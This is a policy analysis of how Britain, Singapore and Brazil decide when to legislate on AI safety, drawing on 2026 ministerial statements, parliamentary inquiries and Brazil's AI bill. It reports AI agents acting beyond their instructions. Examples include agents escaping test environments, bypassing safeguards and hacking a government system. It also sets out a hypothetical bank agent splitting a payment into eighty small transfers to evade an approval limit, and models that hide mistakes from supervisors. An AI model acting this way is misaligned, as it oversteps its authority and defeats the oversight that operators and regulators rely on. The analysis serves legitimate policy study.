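Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, but did not say what would make a law necessary. The minister also spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" without saying how to tell whether Britain had crossed it.

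Narayan spent much of the speech arguing that law is not enough. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, Narayan recalled, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports building up the AI Security Institute, which now has more than a hundred technical specialists. It gives less support to relying on an institute without legal powers, because Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and they could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

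Narayan (2026) was more specific in a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, saying the government was considering how the cyber bill could better address "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Officials were looking at how organisations might identify and report near misses, how to reduce risks that AI spreads from one organisation to another, and how to investigate incidents so others could learn from them. They were also planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

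The description of the risk had changed considerably since 2024, when DSIT wrote that agents might "in the future" be able to reduce human control and that the likelihood of this was debated. Narayan now told Parliament that the risk of serious incidents in which agents "act beyond their instructions" was growing. Such behaviour is close to the definition of an alignment failure. The minister added that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks, which partly concedes that voluntary measures are not enough.

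But most of the action Narayan announced needed no new law. For example, the government would extend the work of two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of eighteen government departments. The following day, Woollacott (2026) asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* whether the new pledges went far enough.

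### The clause on AI companies

A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to put part of it into law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and describes its purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Industry consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow.

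A few days later, Smith described a new clause in the same bill more dramatically, saying it would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world and give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect them and test their systems. The two accounts probably describe the same proposal. To learn why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, an investigator has to examine the model as well as the network, and the company that holds the model is usually abroad. DSIT had anticipated this problem in 2024, when it said it would keep assessing whether binding rules on developers needed to apply outside the UK.

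The clause resembles a standby power, since ministers would settle much of the detail after Parliament had passed it. The very broad discretion also suggests that a minister's judgement, rather than a fixed level of risk, would activate the power. Of the four parts of a trigger, the threshold is again missing. The signal would be an AI-related cyber incident, the government would make the decision, and the consequence would be an inspection or a test. Without a threshold, the power is flexible, but a company cannot predict when it will face an inspection and the public can't tell when ministers ought to have ordered one.

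The clause's focus on cyber security limits which alignment failures it could bring to light. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers would qualify. If an agent falsifies drug trial results because its operator rewards it for positive findings, it has pursued a goal nobody intended, but the incident is not a cyberattack. Whether companies would have to report new kinds of failure depends on the wording of another proposed amendment.

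The clause was not yet law in early December. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" the bill, and announced a further amendment after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The amendment shows how quickly a visible incident can change a bill already before Parliament. However, it only commits the government to review whether the bill's new rules should cover government services, and the incident looks like misuse.

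### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. At the first hearing, on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The members put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee also promised to judge the new protections in the cyber bill against what it heard.

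The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported about five weeks later, on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins with the benefits of AI and argues that the country will not adopt the technology widely unless people trust it. The members thought recent incidents had damaged that trust, and mentioned AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. They concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage the risks. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so ministers could not dismiss the report as the work of the opposition.

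The committee identified ten gaps. The table pairs each one with the closest measure Britain already had or had proposed, drawn mostly from government documents of 2024 and 2026.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest existing arrangement or proposal |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms or of acceptable risk | A 2024 proposal for thresholds based on compute and capability tests, without numbers |
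| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Access by agreement with the developers |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Tests by the AI Security Institute on the models it receives; a plan to explore verification hardware |
| No controls on training, internal deployment or containment | Companies' own safety policies |
| No required safety evidence before release | A 2024 remark that a consensus was emerging on the need to explore such testing |
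| No mandatory incident reporting | 24-hour reporting of serious cyberattacks, once the bill passes |
| No power to stop a system | A 2024 question about when a pause in development might be necessary |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A 2024 question about whether some capabilities should lead to controls |
| Weak liability and redress | DSIT's analysis of the fictional recruitment tool |
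| Weak protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

Irreversible release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and keep a copy. The company can't recall the weights once thousands of people have saved them, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot from its website within an hour. The committee treated such releases separately for this reason, and they are also where evidence gathered after release helps least.

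The right-hand column shows that officials understood fairly early what a law would need to cover. In 2024 DSIT asked about thresholds, pauses, open release and liability, and promised to publish its further thinking. More than two and a half years later, a parliamentary committee listed the same matters as gaps.

The four gaps that matter most for an evidentiary trigger are in defining acceptable risk, getting access to models, reporting incidents and having the power to stop a system. A government needs access to a model to find a danger before release, and incident reports to learn of one afterwards. It needs a definition of acceptable risk to judge whether the danger is serious enough to act on, and the power to stop the system if it is. At present Britain has a minister who could decide, but these four parts depend on companies' cooperation or don't exist.

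If the AI Security Institute tested a model and found that it hides its mistakes from its supervisors, the institute could tell the developer and brief the prime minister, but it could not order the developer to halt the release. If the developer never submitted the model for testing, the institute would have nothing to report. A company that used the model only internally might never tell the government about the problem, so the gap on internal deployment matters as much as the gap on release.

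The powers that would fill these gaps would burden companies to very different degrees. Protecting an employee who reports a danger costs a well-behaved developer almost nothing, while a power to stop a system could cost it a great deal of money. This difference is relevant to the main objection to a British law, which ministers made less than three weeks after the committee reported.

### Would a British law cost access to the best models?

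On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks of AI go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). The Commons committee oversees his department. According to Constantin, the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had both warned about AI in the week leading up to his remarks.

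According to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), Reynolds said that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China, so no single country could pass a law to slow them down. He said a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He accepted that the public wanted clear action on safety.

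There are two objections to a British law, and either could hold without the other. The first is that the law would be ineffective, because Parliament does not control what happens in an American laboratory. The second is that it would harm Britain, because a company might keep its newest models out of the country, or delay them, to avoid the new duties.

Recent events support the worry about access. The American order of June 2026 temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. In his October statement, Narayan described weeks of work with the developers and the US government to retain early access for the AI Security Institute. After such negotiations, the UK government has reason to be careful. If it lost access to the models, it would also lose much of its own evidence about them and tools it uses to defend its computer systems.

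But the June episode can also be used to argue against Reynolds. Britain had no general AI law at the time, and the American order still applied to it. Declining to regulate the companies may make them less likely to withhold a model, but it can't bind the White House. And if access depends on the companies' goodwill, ministers have a lasting reason to avoid annoying the companies whose safety claims they are supposed to check.

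Reynolds's argument is strongest against the kind of law he was opposing, one to slow frontier AI. A pause that applied only in Britain would barely affect development elsewhere, and any company with a choice would avoid it. Most of the committee's ten gaps concern more modest measures. A duty to tell the government about serious incidents caused by models already on sale in Britain wouldn't slow research, and a company seems unlikely to give up a market of about 70 million people to avoid it. But a power to demand a model before release, or to block its release, might well cause the delays Reynolds fears.

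The testing and reporting duties in the EU's AI Act are a partial precedent. The EU's market is more than six times the size of Britain's, so companies have more reason to accept its rules. But Britain could copy parts of the European regime at little extra cost to developers that already comply in Europe. If it wrote stricter rules of its own, it would have to rely on its own leverage.

The government's own bill is hard to reconcile with the objection. If a legal step towards AI companies endangers access, so should a clause that lets officials inspect those companies anywhere in the world. Ministers could reasonably answer that a reserve power imposes no burden until somebody uses it. But that answer also suggests that Parliament could pass other reserve powers, including a power to stop a dangerous system, without driving the companies away.

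Ministers' preferred alternative is an international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Both points are also on the committee's list, so the government and the MPs seem to share some aims but disagree about how to achieve them. An agreement that included the United States and China would answer Reynolds's objections, but it could take years, and Britain would probably need a domestic law to give it effect. DSIT wrote in 2024 that domestic and international approaches "must develop in tandem", which is hard to reconcile with leaving domestic law until the end.

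### The 2024 conditions in December 2026

The previous government's conditions have never bound Labour, but they are still a useful standard because they are much more explicit than "wherever necessary".

By all accounts, the condition on existing legal powers is the closest to being met. DSIT partly conceded it in 2024, and both parliamentary committees found gaps in those powers in 2026. The best evidence is the government's request to Parliament for a power to inspect and test AI companies, which ministers would be unlikely to make if they already had one.

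Ministers have also come close to saying that existing safeguards are inadequate. The prime minister has warned that AI systems may soon build their successors without human control, and that nobody can guarantee to stop this, so presumably he or she doesn't think current protections are enough. The Commons committee said more directly that the models were developing faster than the ability to manage them. But no minister has said so in DSIT's terms, which would raise the question of what the government should do next.

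The record on voluntary measures is more mixed. The leading companies submit models to the AI Security Institute, which was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others in October, and they sent representatives to answer the committee's questions. But former employees testified about safety, agents escaped from test environments, and openly distributed models have spread, some from developers who may have promised Britain nothing. DSIT's condition refers to "all relevant parties", so one important company refusing to cooperate should be enough to meet it. Yet on 30 November Burnham was still asking the companies to be transparent, which suggests he had some faith left in the voluntary approach.

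Accounts differ on whether anyone has identified a targeted remedy. The MPs on the Commons committee listed what was missing, and much of their list applies only to a handful of developers. In October, Breese found disagreement within the government about which risks to address. Ministers have since chosen one narrow measure, the cyber clause, and have not said which of the other gaps they accept.

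The remaining condition is that a law should reduce risk significantly without unduly hindering innovation. Reynolds in effect said in December that this condition is not met, and under the 2024 test, failing one condition is enough to rule out legislation. He may be right about a law to slow down development, but he has not shown that compulsory incident reporting or statutory access to models would also fail the condition. The committee's list gives ministers a way to consider these measures separately.

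Ministers have other reasons to put off a bill. They can do a good deal without one, and have set up an AI taskforce and a cabinet committee that the prime minister will chair. The latest budget also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Amending a bill already in the House of Lords is also much quicker than passing a new one, which would let every faction in Parliament try to add its own demands, including Sobel's ban. On this reading, the cyber clause has partly replaced the law that Labour promised in 2024.

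More incidents like those of 2026 would strengthen the case on safeguards and voluntary measures, much of which ministers already accept. They would do less to persuade Reynolds, because he objects to the effects of a law rather than disputing the size of the danger. A similar American law or a G20 agreement might change his mind. So might the cyber clause, if Parliament passes it and the companies keep releasing their models in Britain.

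## Singapore: a three-part test without fixed thresholds

Singapore's government, like Britain's in 2024, has said what it would consider before regulating AI, but its list is much shorter. In July 2026 MDDI, the ministry for digital development, named three factors and one further condition, and gave a 2024 law on election deepfakes as an example of the approach. Because the law predates the statement, the example shows how the ministry explains a past decision and is weaker evidence of how it will make the next one.

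### The answer of 7 July 2026

The government had promised, in an update to its national AI strategy, to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked which "key risk factors or thresholds" would decide when a high-risk use of AI warranted regulation. MDDI (2026) replied that the need for regulation depends on:

- how people deploy the technology;
- the nature of the harm it may cause;
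- whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively.

The ministry added that if the government finds existing measures inadequate and can design a suitable response, it will ensure "timely implementation". Yeo had asked for factors or thresholds, and the ministry provided only factors.

The third factor is the gap test, which MDDI illustrated with laws that apply whatever tool a person uses. Employers who screen applicants with AI will have to comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can disrupt AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The first two factors cover harm and how risky a use is, but neither sets a threshold.

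The condition about a suitable response works like the British requirement for a targeted remedy, so proof of serious harm would not be enough by itself to justify binding law.

Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. MDDI did not say whether it would. The employment law it mentioned is only a partial substitute, because a ban on unfair hiring doesn't by itself require a person to review a rejection before the applicant hears about it.

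### The elections law

The *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) had its first reading on 9 September 2024. It bans online election advertising that uses digitally made or altered content to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies only if the content is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

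Most of the evidence for the bill came from abroad. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, presented it to Parliament on 15 October 2024 (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). She cited a technology company's research suggesting that deepfake incidents had tripled in India in a year and risen more than fifteenfold in Indonesia. She also described automated phone calls that used a fake of President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in a primary, and a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing election rigging, which spread just before the vote. The politician lost after leading in the polls, though Teo accepted that nobody could be certain the recording was the reason.

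Teo had less evidence from Singapore. More than six in ten Singaporeans in one study worried about deepfakes at the next election, and Teo showed Parliament a deepfake of herself that one person had made in an hour, but she cited no case from a Singaporean election. In her *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), she said the bill rested on a study of "global trends" and a realistic assessment of what could happen in Singapore. The government therefore acted on a demonstrated capability and on harm in other countries, before any comparable harm in Singapore.

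It's less obvious that existing measures were inadequate. Under Singapore's law on online falsehoods, a minister could already order someone to correct or remove a false statement, and an appointed official takes over that power during elections. The Returning Officer, who supervises elections, could order platforms to take down prohibited election advertising. Vulcan Post, an online magazine, reported that MDDI acknowledged the falsehoods law but wanted specific measures for deepfakes of candidates. Teo did not describe a case in which the older powers had failed. MDDI seems to have considered them inadequate because they fitted the problem poorly, which is a fairly low bar for a new law.

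Officials had also worked out a response and considered its limits. Teo said the government had considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes but decided it was unnecessary. It also decided not to cover fakes of celebrities endorsing a candidate, because someone would have to judge how influential each celebrity was.

Suppose a realistic video shows a candidate promising to close a hospital. The candidate declares to the Returning Officer that the video is false, and loses the seat if that declaration is a serious lie. Technical staff check the video for signs of manipulation. If satisfied, the officer orders the platform to take the video down, which the government expects to happen within hours. A social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

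The bill won unanimous support 36 days after its first reading and came into force on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. An election deadline helped speed it through. Iau, reporting for the South China Morning Post, noted that Singapore had to hold a general election by November 2025. Members of parliament also had a personal interest, since the deepfakes would impersonate them. Harms to bank customers or hospital patients, which aren't tied to a date, might not lead to a law so quickly.

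### An agent at a bank

The May question about triggers concerned AI agents, and the test is much harder to apply to them. Suppose a bank in Singapore uses an agent to clear delayed payments and has told it to empty the queue by morning. The agent may send payments of up to S$5,000 without a person's approval. One payment of S$400,000 is on hold. The agent splits it into eighty payments of S$5,000 and sends them all overnight. The recipient withdraws the money abroad, and the bank can't recover it. Nobody told the agent to evade the limit, so this looks like an alignment failure.

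The way the bank deployed the agent favours regulation. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the factors that affect risk in the government's voluntary framework for agents include the sensitivity of the field, access to outside systems, the agent's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed. This agent is high-risk on all of them. But so would be every other payment agent with the same permissions, including those that have never caused trouble, and MDDI has not said how much risk is too much.

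The harm could be described as a loss of S$400,000, which a large bank can absorb by compensating its customer, or as an agent deliberately getting round a safety limit when other banks may be running the same model. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). If the recipient had returned the money, there would be almost no harm to assess, even though the agent would have behaved the same way.

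Whether existing measures are effective depends on their aim. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, holds financial institutions accountable for AI that other companies supply. Existing measures therefore work if the aim is to make someone answer for the loss, because the bank does, but they failed if the aim is to prevent irreversible losses. MDDI's answer is consistent with either aim, and the two aims lead to opposite conclusions about a new law.

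The remaining question is what response would be suitable. The obvious rule would require a person to approve every irreversible action. The framework already recommends this as a voluntary practice, and MDDI said in May that organisations should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. But most bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a strict rule would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A looser version with a cash limit would also be inadequate, because this agent evaded such a limit.

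MAS is working on a technical solution with banks and AI companies. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep records for auditors. It would probably catch an impostor, but unless it also adds up related transfers, it might approve all eighty payments because each was within the agent's authority. While engineers work on such problems, MDDI can truthfully say that no suitable response is ready yet.

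### Guidance as a way to collect evidence

MDDI gave an unusual reason in July for publishing voluntary guidelines, writing that they "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policies. On this view, a guideline is partly an experiment, and its value depends on what information officials collect. They publish what they think is good practice, see what happens, and then decide whether to make it compulsory.

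The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is the clearest case. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator under MDDI, developed it, and Teo launched it on 22 January 2026. The framework covers limiting an agent's risks before use, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA invited feedback and case studies, and offered to acknowledge contributors in later versions. Conventus Law notes that IMDA wanted case studies "demonstrating good practices". A bank that had tested its agent well might gladly submit one, but the bank with the eighty payments has little reason to, so officials will probably learn much more from the collection about which safeguards are practical than about how often agents fail.

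MAS has better evidence because it can inspect the companies it regulates. RegTech Analyst's *MAS unveils new AI risk management guidelines* traces MAS's guidelines to a 2024 review of how key banks used AI and to extensive industry consultation. MAS published recommendations in December 2024 and draft guidelines in November 2025, then took comments until the end of January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, replied that it strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. Trade associations are a good source on what compliance would cost their members, but customers who have lost money seldom respond to such consultations.

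The final guidelines came out on 7 October 2026. Boards must oversee AI risks, and institutions must manage those risks from development to retirement, including for AI they buy. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that institutions may tailor their approach to their own risks. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that some sections take effect only in October 2027 and others a year later, and that MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. Banks will take the guidelines seriously because MAS also supervises them, but the guidelines are not binding law.

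Less is known about the health guidelines. MDDI reported in July that the Ministry of Health had updated them, but did not explain what regulators had learned from the earlier version or how they had gathered that information.

None of the 2026 answers includes an example of a voluntary AI guideline that became mandatory, though guidance may still lead to law. The elections law, the ministry's one example of a successful AI law, took a different route, since Teo did not present it as the result of an earlier guideline. Twenty technology companies had signed a voluntary accord against election deepfakes that February, and Teo cited the accord as proof that the danger was real, though she could equally have cited it as a reason to wait.

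Incident reports could provide evidence that the case studies leave out. On 6 October 2026, Teo told Parliament that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. Members had raised the question because an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government system. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but alerted the Australian authorities only weeks later. Since the developer may be the only one who knows about an attack, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

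Alex Yam, another member, asked whether developers had to notify Singapore promptly of such incidents. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly, which suggests that they have no such duty. He argued that Singapore could not wait for attackers to announce themselves, and that its organisations had to protect themselves. That is good advice against criminals, who won't report their own attacks, but a law could require developers to report incidents caused by their agents.

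Tan Kiat How also said the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting. Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that he said existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, even though agents create new dimensions of risk.

IMDA has since begun to look more closely at agents' behaviour. In a voluntary testing guide published on 14 October, it advises organisations to examine what an agent does throughout a task, as well as its final output. Checking only the output can miss alignment failures, because an agent can reach the right result by forbidden means. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports examples given by the head of IMDA, Ng Cher Pong. One agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, handling an online sale,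 gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller.

Officials therefore know of real cases in which agents did things that nobody had authorised. They have used these cases to improve testing advice, but have not said whether they count as evidence for a law. The government's technology agency is also building a register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. In November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government would assess whether the country might eventually need a national register. A register would at least let officials compare the number of failures with the number of agents in use, which they cannot do from individual cases alone.

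### How consistently the ministry applies the test

Members of parliament have asked about compulsory AI rules often enough in 2026 that the government's replies can be roughly compared. In February, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing", and that it would update its policies as they matured. It did not mention the type of harm or how people were using the tools.

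On 5 August MDDI gave two written answers with different criteria. Cai had asked whether it would make requirements mandatory for agents whose actions have serious consequences, and MDDI referred him to the July answer. Yeo had asked about compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and MDDI said it would monitor developments abroad and the maturity of technical standards, then assess whether to require labels. In September Cassandra Lee asked what would decide whether chatbots in sensitive areas such as health care must disclose certain facts about themselves. MDDI repeated the three factors and kept its existing chatbot guidelines voluntary.

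These answers can be partly reconciled. Technical maturity fits under the July condition, because a law requiring watermarks is not a suitable response if they are easy to remove. Developments abroad fit less well, though a small country has obvious reasons to watch them. A bigger problem is that the ministry listed its factors without applying them. It did not assess in any of these answers how much harm unlabelled content or undisclosed chatbots were causing, or how well existing measures were dealing with it.

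Singapore's position on labels also seems to have softened. In October 2024 Teo told Parliament that major social media services "will be required" to counter the abuse of manipulated content at all times, under a code of practice that the government intended to finalise in 2025. The code would require them to be more open about such content, for example by labelling it. In its August 2026 answer the ministry did not mention the code and was still considering whether to make labelling standards compulsory. It may have learned since 2024 that labels work badly, but it didn't say so.

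Singapore passed its elections law even though the technology was immature. Teo conceded that judging whether a fake was realistic enough to be believed was "not an exact science", and detection tools have to keep changing as deepfakes improve. The government addressed this by asking the candidate, who knows what he or she really said. A similar approach might work for AI agents, since a bank knows what it authorised its agent to do and could be required to report any departure from it. Such a duty would not depend on mature testing standards.

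### Flexibility and its price

A reasonable argument against thresholds is that, if tests of agents are unreliable, a legal limit based on a test score would penalize some safe products and allow some dangerous ones, and companies would learn to pass the test. Teo made a broader version of this argument in September, when she compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations make people willing to fly. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, quotes her as saying that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", but that safeguards for advanced AI are still taking shape. On this view, the government is preparing for binding rules by building its testing capacity and accrediting private testing firms. It had approved five firms by October.

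The comparison with aviation also counts against waiting. Airlines and investigators have long had to report and study accidents and serious near misses, and many safety standards came from that record. The government has followed aviation in waiting for evidence before setting rules, but so far it has not made similar reporting compulsory for AI.

Singapore's size is another reason for caution, because a small market gives the government little leverage over foreign developers. Teo said that no country can tackle AI safety alone, and Singapore plans to promote common testing tools and international standards when it chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027. But size is a weaker argument against rules for companies that deploy AI in Singapore. A bank licensed in Singapore can't easily leave, and the bank decides how much money an AI agent may send.

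Singapore can also wait longer than most countries to legislate, because its parliament can move fast. If a bill takes five weeks, ministers lose little by not writing it in advance. But even a quick law would not return the S$400,000, and waiting works only if ministers recognise when to begin, which the test does little to help them do.

The strongest objection is that the government cannot fail a test without thresholds. After any incident, MDDI could say that existing measures were adequate because somebody was accountable. If that became hard to defend, it could say it had not yet found a suitable response. It could also legislate before anything had happened in Singapore, as it did with election deepfakes. All three decisions would be consistent with the same factors, so nobody outside the government can use those factors to predict what it will do or to show that it has acted too late.

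The factors are still useful because they give members of parliament specific points to press, and Lim, Yeo, Cai and Lee have all pressed them on agents, high-risk uses or chatbots. MDDI could make the test easier to check without setting a numerical threshold. After a serious incident, it could publish its finding on each factor, including whether existing measures had prevented the harm or only compensated for it. It could also explain what response it had rejected. Teo did much of this for the elections bill when she told Parliament which wider bans the government had turned down and why.

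## Brazil: risk categories set in advance, in a bill that has stalled

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would establish a binding law first and then use evidence to decide which AI systems have to meet the law's heavier duties. Singapore, by contrast, is supposed to use evidence to decide whether to have a binding rule at all. The Senate passed the Brazilian bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had apparently still not voted on it in early December 2026.

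Senator Rodrigo Pacheco proposed the bill after a committee of jurists worked on it for a year, as Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recount in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. It drew almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, notes four senators who voted against it. The bill's first article gives its aims, chiefly to protect fundamental rights and encourage responsible innovation, but doesn't mention any finding or event that made a law necessary.

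### The risk categories

The table follows the English translation of the bill published by the law firm Campos Thomaz.

| Category | What falls into it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Listed purposes, including manipulating people into harming themselves or others, predicting crimes from someone's personality, making child sexual abuse material, unfair social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, and live biometric identification in public (with exceptions for police work) | A ban |
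| High risk | Twelve listed uses, including hiring, school admissions, access to essential services, ranking emergency calls, help with medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control | An impact assessment before release, tests, records and human supervision |
| General-purpose systems with systemic risk | Systems whose potential adverse effects would have a significant impact on fundamental rights | Documented tests and remaining risks, and a published summary of training data |
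| Everything else | All other systems the law covers | Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI, protect their data and avoid unlawful discrimination |

The bill defines the first two categories by list. A listed use counts as high-risk, taking into account "the probability and severity of adverse impacts", unless the system only performs a narrow procedural task or has no influence on the decision. The bill also exempts systems built and used solely for national defence, so its ban on autonomous weapons may have little effect on the armed forces.

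Regulators could add uses to the high-risk list on the basis of at least one of these ten criteria:

- the system unlawfully or abusively affects people's legal position and their access to public or essential services;
- it has a high potential for material or moral damage, or for unlawful discrimination;
- it significantly affects a vulnerable group;
- how far the damage can be reversed;
- the system has a history of causing significant damage;
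- it is opaque enough to hinder control or supervision significantly;
- it has a high potential for systemic damage, for example to cybersecurity, or for violence against vulnerable groups;
- how extensive and likely its risks are, allowing for safeguards and expected benefits;
- it poses significant risks to physical, mental or social health;
- it may harm the development or integrity of children and adolescents.

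Only the criterion about a history of damage requires that someone has already been harmed. Under the others, a regulator could act on a test result, an incident abroad or a well-argued forecast. The criterion on opacity comes closest to covering alignment, because a system that misleads its supervisors is hard to supervise.

The bill therefore specifies most of a trigger by naming the signals, the people who decide and the legal consequence, which is more than the Indian, British or Singaporean government has done. The thresholds are much vaguer. "High potential" isn't defined by a number or test, and the criterion on reversibility doesn't set a level, because any damage can be reversed to some degree.

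Procedure has to make up for some of this vagueness. Before adding a use, the regulator would have to consult the public, analyse the rule's likely effects and give companies time to adapt. In *Complementação de Voto*, his report to the Senate committee on the bill, Senator Eduardo Gomes defended an open list because a closed one would become static and unfairly favour companies whose dangerous uses were not on it. To limit regulators' discretion, he also strengthened their duty to give reasons.

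The Senate's changes would stop regulators from acting on some evidence. Gomes removed internet applications from the high-risk list, arguing that the category was too generic and that the law must never restrict free expression. He kept risks to the integrity of information and the democratic process among the criteria for adding new uses, but the ten criteria in Campos Thomaz's text do not include them. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business, researchers and civil society, objects to another article that leaves AI for moderating online content to separate legislation. Under that article, the regulator could not add such systems to the high-risk list, however much harm they caused.

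The bill has no similar procedure for banned uses, so only Congress could add to them. The bill would ban systems for making sexual images of children, and CGI.br wants the ban to cover sexual images of anyone made without their consent. It cites a 2025 survey by Safernet Brasil, which found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

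The bill would require developers of general-purpose and generative systems to assess their products before release and identify any systemic risk. It sets no compute threshold like South Korea's and names no capability test, so developers would make the first judgement about whether the stricter duties apply. The authorities could reclassify a system after hearing the company, but they would need some reason to look at it.

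A developer that finds systemic risk must describe the model, document its tests, manage the risks it can reasonably foresee and record those it cannot remove. None of these duties requires it to withhold a model above a set level of danger. It could list as a remaining risk that its model sometimes deceives its supervisors, and still sell the model. The regulator could ask for that record, but it could also waive or simplify these duties, in which case the record might not exist.

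The definition of systemic risk also depends on fundamental rights. This makes it easy to apply to a chatbot that discriminates against Black applicants, but harder to apply to a model that resists being switched off, because someone would have to explain whose rights were at stake before anything had gone wrong.

### An ambulance system, from assessment to incident report

Suppose a Brazilian company builds an AI system that ranks ambulance calls by urgency, and a city wants to buy it. The company may first carry out a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment that determines the system's risk category, but it doesn't have to. Gomes's committee changed this step from a duty to a good practice, citing economic freedom. A company that does the assessment can expect credit for it if it later faces penalties.

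CGI.br calls it contradictory to make the assessment optional, because the assessment determines whether the other duties apply. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, also wants it to be compulsory. A company that skips the assessment could sincerely believe that its system is low-risk. But if the system ranks emergency calls, the company could learn in a few minutes that it is high-risk, because that use is on the bill's list.

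The company must then assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before release and share the result with the authority for its sector. The assessment covers the risks, the benefits and how well the safeguards work. Its conclusions become public, except for trade secrets. The company must also test the system and keep records of how it operates. As a public body, the city must also record who uses the system and for what purpose, give people access to human review, and stop using the system if the risks cannot be substantially reduced.

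A month later the system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and the patient dies. The company and the city would have to report a "serious security incident" to the sector authority. (The Portuguese word for security also means safety.) The definition includes:

- risks to life and physical integrity;
- interruptions to critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to property or the environment;
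- serious violations of fundamental rights, the integrity of information, free expression or the democratic process.

The authority would check how serious the incident was and could order measures to reverse or limit its effects. In an industry without its own regulator, the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) would take that role.

Under the bill, each sector authority would set the deadline for the report and the criteria for severity, and the duty to report applies only after it has done so. If the health authorities took two years to write these rules, the city would have no duty under this article to report a death during that time.

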